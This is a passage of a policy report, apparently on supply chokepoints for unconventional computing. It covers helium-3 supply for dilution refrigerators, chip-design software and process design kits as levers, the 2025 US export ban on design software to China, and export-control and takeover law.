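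1. A cryocooler of the kind that cools superconducting logic brings the machine to about 4 kelvin.
2. A pump draws helium-3 out of the lower layer through a warmer chamber, at about 0.7 kelvin, where helium-3 evaporates much more easily than helium-4.
3. More helium-3 crosses from the upper layer to replace it, and takes heat from the metal plate that holds the qubits.
4. The pump sends the gas back through the cold parts of the machine, where it turns to liquid and rejoins the upper layer.

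The heat removed per second is roughly

Q = 84 n T²

where n is the number of moles of helium-3 that circulate each second. At a thousandth of a mole per second and 20 millikelvin,

Q = 84 × 0.001 × 0.02² ≈ 34 microwatts

which is close to the 30 microwatts that a large commercial machine guarantees, according to PostQuantum's *Helium-3 Alternatives*, a survey by a quantum consultant. At that rate, 40 litres of gas would go round about every half hour. As in a 4-kelvin cooler, the gas is lost only through leaks and repairs.

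### Could quantum computers do AI work?

Nobody has shown a quantum computer training or running a language model more cheaply than GPUs do. One obstacle is loading the data. At one weight per microsecond, a fast rate for an error-corrected quantum computer, a model with 8 billion weights would take more than two hours to load. An H100 reads that many one-byte weights from its memory in under 3 milliseconds. A quantum memory that supplies many weights at once might help, but nobody has built a large one.

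Recent research is more promising for specialized tasks than for today's AI models. In 2025, Google researchers trained generative models on a 68-qubit superconducting processor and argued that such models could learn patterns beyond the reach of ordinary computers. Those patterns came from quantum physics rather than from text or images. The same year, Marco Cerezo and colleagues argued that ordinary computers can simulate many of the quantum models that researchers know how to train, sometimes using a few initial quantum measurements. In 2026, Haimeng Zhao and colleagues proved that a small quantum computer could classify a long stream of ordinary data with exponentially less memory than an ordinary computer. This saving in machine size is theoretical and requires error-corrected qubits.

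A quantum computer for AI might not need helium-3. According to PostQuantum, designs based on trapped ions, neutral atoms or light do not need a millikelvin cooling stage.

### Who has the tritium?

Half of any amount of tritium turns into helium-3 in 12.3 years. One gram is about a third of a mole, and a mole of gas fills 22.4 litres, so a gram eventually yields

22.4 / 3.016 ≈ 7.4 litres

The share that decays in the first year is

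1 − 2^(−1/12.3) ≈ 5.5%

so a gram of tritium gives about 0.4 litres of helium-3 in that year and slightly less in each year that follows.

USGS (2026) puts world helium-3 production at 40,000 litres in both 2024 and 2025, mostly from Canada, Russia and the United States. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, removes helium-3 from its tritium at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, and the Department of Energy's isotope programme sells it.

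The Canadian gas comes from heavy-water power reactors, where neutrons gradually create tritium in the water. Ontario Power Generation has filtered out this tritium since 1990. Its subsidiary Laurentis began extracting helium-3 from the stored tritium in 2021, with Air Liquide as distributor. South Korea runs a similar tritium plant, and Romania is building one. Russia was a large supplier, but Western buyers have had almost no access to its gas since 2022.

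For years the NNSA treated the size of its helium-3 stock and its yearly output as classified, because outsiders could use them to work out how much tritium the country had. The agency relaxed its rules in 2010 and now reports an output of 8,000 to 10,000 litres a year. Each gram of tritium produces 0.4 litres of helium-3 a year, so this output implies roughly 20 to 25 kilograms of tritium.

There is still little public information about the helium-3 market. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the isotope programme in *Managing Critical Isotopes* (2026). It counted 583 shipments of helium-3 in six years but published no quantities. Only two other isotopes had more shipments. In that time, the programme completed only six full market assessments across all its isotopes. It had no systematic way of estimating demand and had not set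 up the advisory committee that the law required by November 2022. The department accepted all four of GAO's recommendations and plans to act on them by October 2027.

### The shortage of 2008 to 2010

The United States had about 235,000 litres of helium-3 in 2001, when consumption was low. After the attacks of 11 September, the government began installing radiation monitors at ports and borders to detect smuggled nuclear material. Each monitor held about 50 litres of helium-3, which absorbs neutrons well. By 2010 the stock had fallen to roughly 50,000 litres, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Helium-3 Shortage* (2011).

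Secrecy delayed the response to the helium-3 shortage. GAO's *Managing Critical Isotopes* (2011) reports that the isotope programme sold the gas without knowing how much the NNSA had left. The programme estimated demand partly by logging telephone calls. In 2008 it recorded nine callers who wanted 1,226 litres in total, while Linde, the company that purified the gas, put that year's demand at nearly 60,000 litres. Russia, which had been selling about 25,000 litres a year in the United States, stopped late in 2008 without explanation.

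The US government suspended its helium-3 auctions and in 2009 began rationing the gas. It gave first priority to uses with no alternative, such as physics experiments at very low temperatures, second to monitors at foreign ports, and third to projects on which it had already spent heavily. It allocated none to monitors at American borders. The system was easy to enforce because all the government's gas went through Linde, which checked each order with an official before shipping it.

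Rationing also created two prices. Buyers with an American allocation paid $365 to $450 a litre in 2009 and 2010, but elsewhere the price rose from under $100 to more than $2,000. According to Physics Today's *DOE begins rationing helium-3* (2010), the head of the Dutch refrigerator maker Leiden Cryogenics paid $2,150 a litre for 50 litres and complained that the system was unfair to scientists outside the United States. The International Atomic Energy Agency asked the US government for 2,800 litres for nuclear inspections and received 1,800.

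Even favoured users had trouble getting helium-3. A scientist at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, waited seven months for an answer to his request for 23 litres for a quantum computing project funded by American intelligence. Scarcity was only part of the problem, since researchers received just 452 of the 1,800 litres that officials had set aside for low-temperature research in fiscal 2010.

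Most users eventually switched to substitutes. Makers of border monitors adopted tubes lined with boron-10, which also absorbs neutrons, and doctors who had used helium-3 to image lungs moved to xenon-129. The DOE Isotope Program's *Supply and Demand of Helium-3 (He-3)* now projects federal demand at less than 6,000 litres a year. The shortage shows that a government can allocate helium-3 as long as it owns the supply, and that any buyer with an alternative will switch when prices are high. Dilution refrigerators have no alternative, because no other stable substance behaves as helium-3 does at the temperatures they reach.

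### How many refrigerators could the supply fill?

A mid-sized dilution refrigerator needs about 40 litres of helium-3, although small ones have used 20 and one large machine took 180. The world's entire output would fill about 1,000 machines a year, but detectors and other research also use helium-3, and Russia's share is mostly unavailable to Western companies.

PostQuantum estimates that supply falls short by 20,000 to 40,000 litres a year. Refrigerators alone can hardly explain that gap, since 20,000 litres would fill 500 of them. The chief executive of the American refrigerator maker Maybell Quantum says only a few hundred quantum computers exist, though he expects tens of thousands eventually, according to Space Insider's *Interlune Announces Two Buyers of Moon-Mined Helium-3*. Ten thousand computers with one ordinary refrigerator each would need 400,000 litres, or ten years of world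 production.

Larger quantum computers may need as much helium-3 as several refrigerators. DARPA (2025), the Pentagon's research agency, describes Colossus, a platform at the American physics laboratory Fermilab with ten dilution units to cool 5 cubic metres to 20 millikelvin. At 40 litres per unit, it would hold 400 litres, so 10,000 such machines would need a century of helium-3 output. DARPA questions whether combining so many units is practical.

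Price estimates vary widely. Gizmodo cites a 2024 estimate of about $2,500 a litre, while The Quantum Insider's *Bluefors Enters Deal to Secure Lunar Helium-3 Supply From Interlune* (2025) gives a range of $2,000 to $15,000. Filling a 40-litre machine would cost $100,000 at the 2024 estimate and $600,000 at the top of the range. Ordinary dilution refrigerators sell for around a million dollars, so the gas has become a large part of the cost.

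| Country | Makers of dilution refrigerators |
|---|---|
| Finland | Bluefors |
| Britain | Oxford Instruments NanoScience, which the American company Quantum Design agreed to buy in 2025 |
| Netherlands | Leiden Cryogenics |
| France | CryoConcept, part of Air Liquide |
| United States | Maybell Quantum, FormFactor |
| Canada | Zero Point Cryogenics |
| Japan | Ulvac Cryogenics |
| China | Origin Quantum, QuantumCTek |

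Bluefors, a leading maker of dilution refrigerators, is one of the world's largest buyers of helium-3. China can also build the refrigerators. However, it has virtually no helium-3 of its own and depends almost entirely on Russia and the United States, according to The Quantum Insider's *China’s Research Advance Could Allow Non-Helium Cooling of Quantum Computers* (2024). The United States could stop its own sales but would need Canada's help to cut off the other main Western source, and neither country could stop Russia from selling. China also has heavy-water reactors and nuclear weapons, so it could probably build up a supply from its own tritium, though slowly.

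### More helium-3, from the Earth or the Moon

Governments could make more tritium in reactors, but it decays into helium-3 slowly. A programme that made a kilogram of tritium every year would eventually yield about 7,500 litres of helium-3 a year, but after ten years it would yield only 43% of that.

Ordinary helium is a quicker source. It contains a trace of helium-3, which boils at 3.2 kelvin, while helium-4 boils at 4.2, so a plant can separate the two by distillation. In July 2026 the American company Interlune (2026) announced that it had produced 99% pure helium-3 this way. The remaining 1% shouldn't be a problem for refrigerator makers if it is helium-4, since they already mix the two.

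Interlune says its equipment could recover up to 2.5 kilograms a year, or about 18,600 litres, if every American helium plant used it. At the plants' 2025 output of 81 billion litres, the recoverable share would have to be

18,600 / 81,000,000,000 ≈ 0.23 parts per million

A government study in 1990 found between 0.07 and 0.24 parts per million of helium-3 in the helium from American gas. Interlune's figure therefore depends on helium near the top of that range and almost no losses. At 0.2 parts per million with half recovered, the yield would be about 8,100 litres, still enough to nearly double American production.

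The cost looks manageable. The Congressional Research Service cited estimates of $34 to $300 a litre for the extra energy, plus tens of millions of dollars for a plant. At today's prices, a plant that produced a few thousand litres a year could pay for itself quickly. Control of part of the supply would then shift from the agencies that hold tritium to the companies that liquefy helium. Qatar could become a producer once its plants recover.

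In the longer term, Interlune plans to mine helium-3 that the solar wind has left in the Moon's soil. Bluefors has agreed to buy up to 10,000 litres a year from 2028 to 2037, according to Quantum Computing Report, and Maybell has ordered thousands of litres. Interlune says its binding orders total nearly $500 million. If Bluefors took its full 100,000 litres, the average price would be less than $5,000 a litre.

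Cold Facts, a cryogenics magazine, reports that a swimming pool's volume of lunar soil yields about three litres of helium-3, so supplying Bluefors in full would require processing about nine pools of soil a day. NASA is paying $6.9 million towards a small extraction test that may fly in 2028, and Interlune hopes to have a pilot plant on the Moon by 2029. Particle News reports that the first deliveries will come from sources on Earth.

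### Refrigerators without helium-3

Magnetic refrigeration uses the same effect as the rare-earth beads in small cryocoolers, but a magnet controls it. A strong field lines up the atomic magnets, which releases heat, and the machine carries that heat away. It then isolates the material and weakens the field, which cools the material. In the ideal case the temperature drops in proportion to the field:

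T₂ = T₁ × B₂ / B₁

so a material that starts at 3 kelvin in a field of 6 tesla would reach 50 millikelvin at 0.1 tesla. A machine with several such stages can take turns and cool continuously.

The German company kiutra has built a helium-3-free refrigerator that stays below 30 millikelvin and has enough wiring for a five-qubit processor. It removes about 3 microwatts of heat at 50 millikelvin. A large dilution refrigerator should remove about sixty times as much at that temperature, based on the rule that its cooling power rises with the square of temperature. Kiutra's next model is supposed to remove 20 microwatts at 20 millikelvin, two thirds of the large dilution refrigerator's guaranteed cooling power, but customers won't receive the first units until 2027. In January, DARPA (2026) asked for ideas for linked coolers that need no helium-3 below one kelvin, and ruled out proposals that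 would only reduce its use.

Chinese researchers are working on the same problem. In February 2026 a team described an alloy of europium, cobalt and aluminium that reached 106 millikelvin in a magnetic cooler, according to All About Industries' *New Alloy Cools Quantum Chips Without Helium-3*. It conducts heat 10 to 100 times as well as earlier materials, many of which got cold but poorly cooled whatever was attached to them. But 106 millikelvin is still too warm for ordinary superconducting qubits. At that temperature, r for a 5-gigahertz qubit is about 0.10, so heat would leave it in the wrong state roughly one time in eleven. The alloy could cool some sensors now, or serve as one stage of a colder machine. Another Chinese group has replaced helium-3 with helium-4 in a cooler for sensors, but South China Morning Post's *Could this Chinese helium cooling system give quantum tech a lift?*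 quotes a scientist who doubts that a laboratory device would last for years in the field.

Qubits that work at higher temperatures would remove the need for helium-3. In 2024 researchers at the Australian company Diraq ran qubits made from single electrons in silicon at just above 1 kelvin. Operations on two qubits succeeded 98.92% of the time. Error correction becomes practical at about 99.5%, so the error rate would have to fall by roughly half. Bluefors already sells a refrigerator for such temperatures that uses only helium-4. It removes at least 200 milliwatts of heat, more than 6,000 times what Bluefors guarantees for its large dilution refrigerator at 20 millikelvin, so far more wiring and control electronics could operate beside the qubits.

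## Could design software serve as a control point?

Engineers need specialised software to design photonic and superconducting chips, and American companies sell most of the leading photonic tools. In 2025 the United States cut China off from the main chip-design programs for about six weeks, but Chinese engineers mostly kept working because their installed copies still ran. A ban lasting several years would hurt designers of ordinary chips badly, but photonic and superconducting designers can do much more of their work with open-source programs. They would find it harder to work without a process design kit than without commercial software. The kit is the set of files in which a foundry describes the components it can make and how they behave.

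### What does the software do?

A photonic designer first simulates how light passes through each component. A common method divides space into small cells and calculates the electric and magnetic fields in every cell, one tiny time step after another. Smaller cells also need shorter steps, so the work grows as

work ∝ 1 / Δ⁴

where Δ is the width of a cell. Halving the width means eight times as many cells and twice as many steps. With 20-nanometre cells, a block of 10 × 10 × 2 micrometres contains 25 million of them, and a layer of the same thickness across a one-centimetre chip would contain a million times as many. Designers therefore simulate one component at a time and record how much light leaves each of its ports, and with what delay. A second program uses these records to simulate the whole circuit.

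Next comes the layout. Ordinary chips consist mostly of straight lines at right angles, but waveguides have to curve gently or they leak light. Layout files usually store a curve as a polygon with many short edges. If a circle of radius R has N edges, the largest gap between the edge and the true curve is

e = R × (1 − cos(π/N))

A ring with a radius of 10 micrometres needs about 220 edges to keep that gap near 1 nanometre. Finally, the software checks that the drawing obeys the foundry's rules, such as the minimum spacing between two waveguides, and that it matches the intended circuit. Rule checkers written for right angles tend to raise false alarms on curves.

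Timing is the main difficulty in superconducting logic. Almost every gate needs a clock pulse, whereas an ordinary chip sends its clock only to the cells that store bits. At 50 gigahertz, a clock tick lasts 20 picoseconds. A pulse travels roughly 100 micrometres per picosecond along a superconducting wire, so an extra millimetre of wire delays it by half a tick. Design software has to place the gates and route the wires so that each pulse arrives in the right tick.

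The software also has to calculate each wire's inductance from its shape and neighbours, a step called extraction. In a 21-picohenry loop that holds one flux quantum, eight extra micrometres of wire would lower the current from 99 to 83 microamperes. That 16% error is more than half of what a gate typically tolerates.

### Who supplies the tools?

| Supplier | Home country | Main photonic tools |
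|---|---|---|
| Synopsys | United States | Lumerical simulators; OptoCompiler for layout |
| Keysight | United States | RSoft simulators |
| Cadence | United States | Virtuoso layout software, with an extension for curves |
| Siemens EDA | United States, German-owned | L-Edit for layout; Calibre for checking rules |
| Luceda | Belgium | IPKISS for layout and circuit design |
| GDSFactory | Open source, with a paid American version | Layout, checking and links to simulators |
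| Latitude Design Automation, Max-Optics | China | Layout and circuit software; simulators |

The FTC's *In the Matter of Synopsys, Inc. and ANSYS, Inc.* gives the best public figures for photonic simulation. In 2023 Lumerical had the largest share of the world market and RSoft the second largest. Together they had more than 60%, and nearly a dozen smaller suppliers shared the rest, so the Herfindahl index was at least 1,900.

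Synopsys, which owned RSoft, was then buying Lumerical's owner, Ansys, for $35 billion. The FTC required Synopsys to sell RSoft to Keysight so that the two products would keep competing. The merger closed on 17 July 2025, according to Synopsys (2025), and Keysight completed its purchase that October. Both leading simulators are still subject to American law, so grouping suppliers by country gives a concentration index of at least 3,600.

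The open-source alternative is unusually strong. ICFO, a photonics institute near Barcelona, says GDSFactory has more than 3 million downloads and that its paid version supports over 25 foundries. GDSFactory works with both Lumerical and MEEP, a free simulator that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A designer can therefore go from a first simulation to a finished drawing without a commercial licence.

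IARPA contributed much to the development of superconducting design tools. In *Recent Progress in Design Automation of Superconductor Circuits*, Schindler and Fourie (2026) write that designers long relied on a loose collection of in-house programs, and manual work limited circuits to around 10,000 junctions. IARPA's SuperTools programme ran from 2017 to 2022 and aimed to cover every step from a logic description to a foundry-ready layout, according to Holmes (2022). It funded Synopsys and a group of universities called ColdFlux. The final goal was to design circuits of 10 million junctions, later reduced to 1 million.

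Schindler and Fourie work at Stellenbosch University in South Africa and at its spin-off SUN Magnetics, which develops several of the tools in their survey:

| Task | Open-source, free or academic tools | Commercial tools |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating pulses | JoSIM, WRspice | JoSIM-Pro, Synopsys HSPICE |
| Extracting inductance | Lmeter/3D-MLSI, last updated in 2004 | SUN Magnetics' InductEx, Synopsys StarRC |
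| Choosing and placing gates | qPALACE, Yosys | Synopsys Design Compiler |
| Checking the layout | SPiRA | InductEx-LVS, Cadence Assura |

The simulator JoSIM has simulated a clock network with 3.7 million junctions, over four times as many as the largest SFQ chip, in 95 minutes with 65 gigabytes of memory. The network repeats a few simple circuits, so a processor of that size would be much harder to design, but the simulator evidently doesn't limit the size of these chips.

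Inductance extraction is the step most exposed to a ban. If the United States barred Synopsys from selling its extraction tool abroad, a foreign designer could still buy one from SUN Magnetics, a South African company, unless South Africa joined the ban or SUN Magnetics were subject to US export rules.

### The 2025 ban

On 23 May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, wrote to Cadence and Siemens, and on 29 May it sent Synopsys a similar letter. The letter to Cadence required a licence to supply design software and related technology to anyone in China, or to a Chinese military user anywhere. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) explains that BIS usually writes such letters to stop sales to particular buyers, and that applying them to all Chinese companies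 was new.

BIS cited the risk of military use. Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025) describes the ban as a response to Beijing's slow approval of rare-earth exports. (EDA, or electronic design automation, is the industry's name for chip-design software.)

In theory, the United States had strong leverage. Wang's *China delays Synopsys–Ansys deal amid heightened US tech export curbs* reports that Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens together had more than 70% of China's design software market. RCR Wireless' *Synopsys suspends China sales; Ansys merger gets FTC nod* puts their share at 80%.

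Installed software kept running, but the suppliers could not update it. Synopsys at first stopped all sales in China and closed its support website to users there, including local employees of multinational companies. By mid-June it had resumed selling some testing hardware and ready-made circuit designs, but not its core software.

Trey Campbell, Synopsys's head of investor relations, said that contracts typically run for 2.5 to 3.5 years and that customers would "go dark at some point". If contracts last T years and their end dates are spread evenly, the share that expires during a ban of length t is

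share = t / T

If design software contracts last three years and their expiry dates are spread evenly, only about 4% of customers (40/1,095) would have a contract expire during a 40-day ban. A one-year ban would affect a third of them. Losing access to updates could cause trouble sooner, because a foundry's newest process may require the latest version of a program.

BIS withdrew the restrictions on 2 July, after trade talks in London. Hemmelgarn (2025) announced the next day that Siemens had restored full access and resumed sales.

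The financial effect is hard to isolate. China provided about 16% of Synopsys's revenue in its 2024 financial year and 12% of Cadence's, according to Stocktwits' *Trump Administration Tells Cadence, Synopsys, Siemens To Stop Selling Chip Design Software*. Synopsys withdrew its forecasts for the quarter and the year one day after issuing them. Its revenue for May to July was $1.74 billion, below the $1.77 billion analysts had expected, and its shares fell sharply (SiliconANGLE, *Shares of Synopsys crater after export restrictions derail China sales*, 2025). On the earnings call, Synopsys chief executive Sassine Ghazi blamed disrupted design projects in China, but also problems at a large foundry customer and the company's own product decisions. Wang links a 28% fall in Synopsys's Chinese revenue to the ban, but the quarter of that fall appears to have ended in April, before the letters.

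Shares in the Chinese suppliers Empyrean, Primarius and Semitronix jumped immediately (Yicai Global's *Chinese Chip Design Software Stocks Jump as Synopsys, Cadence Weigh Impact*). Empyrean has since bought or invested in other companies to fill gaps in its software for checking designs, placing components and simplifying logic, according to Li's *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools* (2026). Analysts quoted in June 2026 still thought American dominance would be hard to break (Cao's *Can Huawei’s breakthrough help China’s chip design software firms catch US rivals?*, 2026).

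Beijing had leverage too, because Synopsys wanted its approval to merge with Ansys. China's competition regulator chose to review the deal even though it fell below the usual size threshold. It delayed its decision during the ban, then approved the merger on 14 July with conditions that last at least ten years. Slaughter and May's *SAMR Issues Three Conditional Clearances after Year-long Hiatus* reports that Synopsys must honour existing contracts and supply Chinese customers on fair and non-discriminatory terms. If Washington imposed the ban again, Synopsys would have to comply and might face penalties in China.

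The 2025 ban only partly tests whether design software could serve as a control point in photonics. The letters bound only the companies that received them, and Kirkland & Ellis does not list Ansys, which owned Lumerical at the time, among the recipients. Synopsys now owns Lumerical, so a similar letter to Synopsys today could cover it as well.

### Would a ban work on the new kinds of chip?

The best argument for such a ban is that engineers rarely change tools. The FTC found that photonic designers build their models around the program they use, face high switching costs and tend to keep it for a long time. Suppliers also control licences. A commercial program usually checks with a licence server when it starts. That server is often in the customer's own building and reads a file with an expiry date, so the supplier can refuse to renew the licence but can't easily end it early. If the program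 runs on the supplier's computers instead, the supplier can cut customers off immediately and see how much each one uses it.

A ban would also affect photonic computers because they contain electronics. Lightmatter's processor has 50 billion transistors, which nobody could lay out with GDSFactory. A Chinese company building a similar processor would need ordinary chip-design software from one of the three big suppliers or from a Chinese rival such as Empyrean.

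But software is easy to copy, and users can remove its licence checks. Even official sales have reached forbidden customers. According to BIS, Cadence's Chinese subsidiary sold or lent controlled products 56 times between 2015 and 2020 to an alias of the National University of Defense Technology, which was on an American blacklist. Cadence admitted that employees in China had knowingly transferred the technology, and BIS fined it $95 million in July 2025. Online licence checks alone would not have stopped these transfers, because the supplier's own staff helped the buyer get around the rules.

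New tools are also getting easier to write. The equations for light and Josephson junctions are in textbooks, and AI now writes much of the world's new code. Some investors fear that AI will replace commercial design software. Synopsys is building AI into its products, and in September 2026 it agreed with OpenAI to develop a model called GPT-Synopsys. Synopsys's product chief, Ravi Subramanian, told Nikkei Asia that the company was also exploring work with Chinese AI laboratories on similar tools for China. BIS would have to decide whether such a model counts as design software.

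AI cannot deduce from textbooks how a particular factory's chips will turn out. Designers need measurements for that, and the foundry has them.

### Is the process design kit a firmer lever?

A process design kit lists the layers a foundry can print, the rules for drawing a design, and ready-made components with their measured behaviour. If a foundry's waveguides tend to come out a few nanometres narrower than drawn, a designer with the kit can correct for this in advance. Without it, the designer must pay for test chips and usually wait months for each batch.

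Foundries normally release a commercial kit only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, even when the design program is free. Commercial kits include one that the chip designer OpenLight offers for a Tower process through GDSFactory (eeNews Europe's *OpenLight in open source photonics tool deal*) and one for GlobalFoundries' silicon photonics process, which Luceda Photonics (2026) announced in March.

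A design kit can be copied like any other file, but a stolen copy is of little use unless the foundry agrees to make the chip. The foundry also receives the finished layout, so it can count the modulators and detectors. It would probably notice that a large grid of them is not a transceiver, although it cannot see what the owner plans to compute. A government that wanted to track photonic processors would learn more from a few foundries than from thousands of software users.

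Withholding kits would also have limited effect. GDSFactory lists several photonic kits that anyone can download without a confidentiality agreement, including ones from the British foundry service Cornerstone, Finland's VTT and the Swiss lithium niobate company Luxtelligence. These are enough for training engineers and testing ideas, but not for volume production. In superconducting electronics, the ColdFlux team's academic software already models eight fabrication processes. China's own foundries can also write kits for their customers, and foreign governments have no control over those.

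BIS has focused more on foundries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 left them fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is not a restricted AI processor, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This part of the rule concerns advanced logic chips, so it could apply to the electronics in a photonic processor if they come from a 12-nanometre line like Lightmatter's. It probably does not apply to the optical chips beside them or to a superconducting chip with features hundreds of nanometres wide.

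## What can governments control in law, and what have such controls achieved?

Governments can require licences for listed exports, apply their rules to foreign products made with their technology, and block takeovers. These laws cover only some of the specialised inputs that photonic, superconducting and neuromorphic computers need. Past controls raised prices quickly and sometimes delayed a rival for years. They also pushed buyers to use less of the restricted goods, find other suppliers or make their own.

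### The American rule of September 2024

On 6 September 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security added quantum computers and several of their components to the goods that need an American export licence. Its *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) explains the new entries, some of which also affect superconducting digital computers.

| Item | When it needs a licence | Would a superconducting digital computer use it? |
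|---|---|---|
| Very cold refrigerator | Removes at least 600 microwatts at or below 0.1 K for more than 48 hours | No |
| Two-stage pulse-tube cooler | Removes at least 1.5 watts at 4.2 K | Yes, in a small machine |
| Ordinary semiconductor chip (CMOS) | Designed to work at 4.5 K or below | Yes, for memory and amplifiers |
| Quantum computer | Has at least 34 connected, fully controlled qubits, with error rates below set limits | No |

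Some electronic copies of the rule give the first limit as 600 milliwatts, because the Greek letter for "micro" has turned into an m. Microwatts must be right. A large dilution refrigerator that removes 30 microwatts at 0.02 kelvin should remove about

30 × (0.1 / 0.02)² = 750 microwatts

at 0.1 kelvin, so the limit falls just below the strongest commercial machines. BIS chose it to catch refrigerators for larger quantum computers and leave most research equipment alone. A magnetic refrigerator without helium-3 would also need a licence if it became powerful enough.

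BIS wrote the entry for cold semiconductor chips with qubits in mind, but it also covers the memory that many designers want to place beside superconducting logic. The rule does not cover the large helium plants that would cool a big superconducting computer, because they work near 4 kelvin and are not pulse tubes.

The licence requirement applies to exports to every country. BIS expects to approve sales to close allies and refuse sales to China and Russia, and it judges the rest case by case. Countries with equivalent controls can receive the goods under an exception, without individual licences. BIS used this arrangement because the Wassenaar members, who include Russia and decide unanimously, had not agreed on the new entries. Spain, France, Britain and Canada had already adopted similar controls.

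An older Wassenaar entry covers superconducting digital circuits directly. It applies when a gate's switching delay multiplied by its power is below 10⁻¹⁴ joules. A junction that uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules per switching event is at 1/50,000 of that limit, so an American company would need a licence to send a chip made with such junctions to China.

Neuromorphic chips have moved the other way. The 2024 rule deleted an old entry for "neural network integrated circuits" because a newer one covers AI chips by their performance. Its score is

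P = R × b

where R is the number of operations per second, in trillions, and b is the number of bits in each. In October 2023 BIS set the main limit at 4,800. Nvidia's A100 scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. Lightmatter's photonic processor scores only 65.5 × 16 = 1,048, or twice that under the other way of counting operations, and IBM's NorthPole about 200 × 8 = 1,600. The entry refers to chips with digital processing units, so it is also unclear how it would apply to a processor that does its arithmetic with light or analogue currents.

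### How far does a country's law reach?

The US foreign direct product rule covers some goods that never enter the United States. A foreign-made chip can need a US licence if the factory used certain American technology or equipment. The rule applies to Biren, which makes GPUs that Lightelligence connects with optical links, so TSMC would need a US licence to make Biren's chips in Taiwan.

A separate test looks at what a foreign product contains:

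share = value of controlled American parts / price of the product

Most foreign-made goods going to China need a licence under this test only if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of their price. A European refrigerator that sells for $1 million and contains $100,000 of such parts has a share of 10%, so the test would not require a licence.

China has copied both ideas. Its suspended rare-earth rules of October 2025 cover some foreign goods if Chinese material makes up as little as 0.1% of their value. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) notes that the rules' terms closely resemble the American ones.

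Companies cannot always avoid these rules by buying through a subsidiary. In June 2026, Washington issued guidance on AI chip sales to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries. Lawyers saw it mostly as a clarification, because existing rules already covered those subsidiaries (Liu, 2026, *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*).

### Blocking a takeover

Export controls are of little use if a foreign buyer can acquire the company that has the knowledge. In December 2022, Britain stopped a Shanghai company from buying HiLight Research, which designs chips for optical transceivers. Earlier that year it blocked the sale of Pulsic, a chip-design software company, and stopped a Beijing company from licensing the University of Manchester's design for a chip that processes images inside each pixel. British law therefore covers the transfer of a design as well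 as the sale of a company.

Germany withdrew its approval for a Chinese takeover of the laser-equipment maker Aixtron in October 2016. The United States then blocked the part of the deal that involved Aixtron's American business, and the buyer gave up. In 2020 the Dutch government lent SMART Photonics €20 million to help keep the company in the Netherlands. Since 2023, Dutch law has listed photonics as a technology in which even small investments may need review.

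Bulletins from Shenzhen's commerce authority reported that the European Union had strengthened its screening framework by July 2026 and that France had tightened its own rules by August. But screening cannot stop a rival from hiring a company's engineers or developing the same product itself.

### China's draft on AI technologies

China's newest AI controls are a draft revision of its technology catalogue, which covers know-how rather than goods. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) interprets China's addition of battery technologies in July 2025 as a sign that Beijing believes it leads the world in them.

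On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies to its export controls, 23 in AI and 17 in solar power and biomedicine. It would ban the export of 14 and require permission for the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The bans would cover the core technology of AI models trained on China's most sensitive data and of some AI agents for defence, government and critical infrastructure.

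*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) lists three conditions, any of which would put a model's core technology on the restricted list: at least 10²⁶ training operations, at least 2 trillion weights, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. The operation count is harder to apply to analogue machines, but the other two conditions do not depend on the hardware and would still work if developers began to train models on photonic hardware.

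The draft also restricts design technology for "2.5-dimensional" and "3-dimensional" AI chips, in which several pieces of silicon sit side by side on a shared base or are stacked. Photonic processors often combine optical and electronic chips this way. Lightelligence might therefore need permission to transfer a future design abroad, even if the final catalogue never mentions photonics.

Technology already made public through open-source release or published papers would be exempt. Access to a model through a website, an app or a programming interface would be exempt too, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reports.

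### Which inputs are still missing from the lists?

Several special inputs appear to have no entry of their own in the American, European or Chinese export lists:

| Kind of computer | Inputs without an entry | Nearest existing controls |
|---|---|---|
| Photonic | Thin-film lithium niobate wafers; silicon photonic chips; steady lasers of a few hundred milliwatts | Chinese licences for indium phosphide; Western limits on analogue modulators and stronger lasers |
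| Superconducting digital | Large 4-kelvin helium plants; Gifford–McMahon coolers | Wassenaar entry for the circuits; Western limits on pulse tubes and cold semiconductor chips; Chinese licences for gadolinium |
| Neuromorphic | Resistive memory cells; processors below the AI chip limits | Western controls on advanced chipmaking; Chinese licences for germanium, antimony and tellurium |

The laser gap exists because officials set the limits with other uses in mind. The Wassenaar limit for a single high-quality laser with a wavelength of up to 1.51 micrometres is 1.5 watts, far above the 400 milliwatts that suits a photonic computer. The 2024 American rule also leaves out process design kits unless they include component libraries for chips already on the list.

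A government can still stop a sale of unlisted goods if the buyer is on a blacklist or plans a prohibited use. But the seller has to know who the buyer is, which is difficult when goods pass through dealers.

### What happened after China restricted rare earths in 2010?

China mined about 97% of the world's rare earths in 2010 and cut its export quota that year to about 30,000 tonnes, from 50,000 in 2009. In September 2010, after a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese coastguard ships, traders reported that China had stopped shipments to Japan. Simon Evenett and Johannes Fritz later found little sign in the trade data of an embargo aimed specifically at Japan, though the quota cut is not disputed.

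Outside China, the price of neodymium oxide rose from about $20 a kilogram in 2009 to an average of over $200 in 2011, and dysprosium oxide rose from about $115 to more than $1,400. Prices then fell sharply, before new mines were producing much. Eugene Gholz, a political scientist who studied the episode in 2014, attributed the fall partly to manufacturers using less and exporters smuggling or finding loopholes in China's export quotas. China dropped the quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

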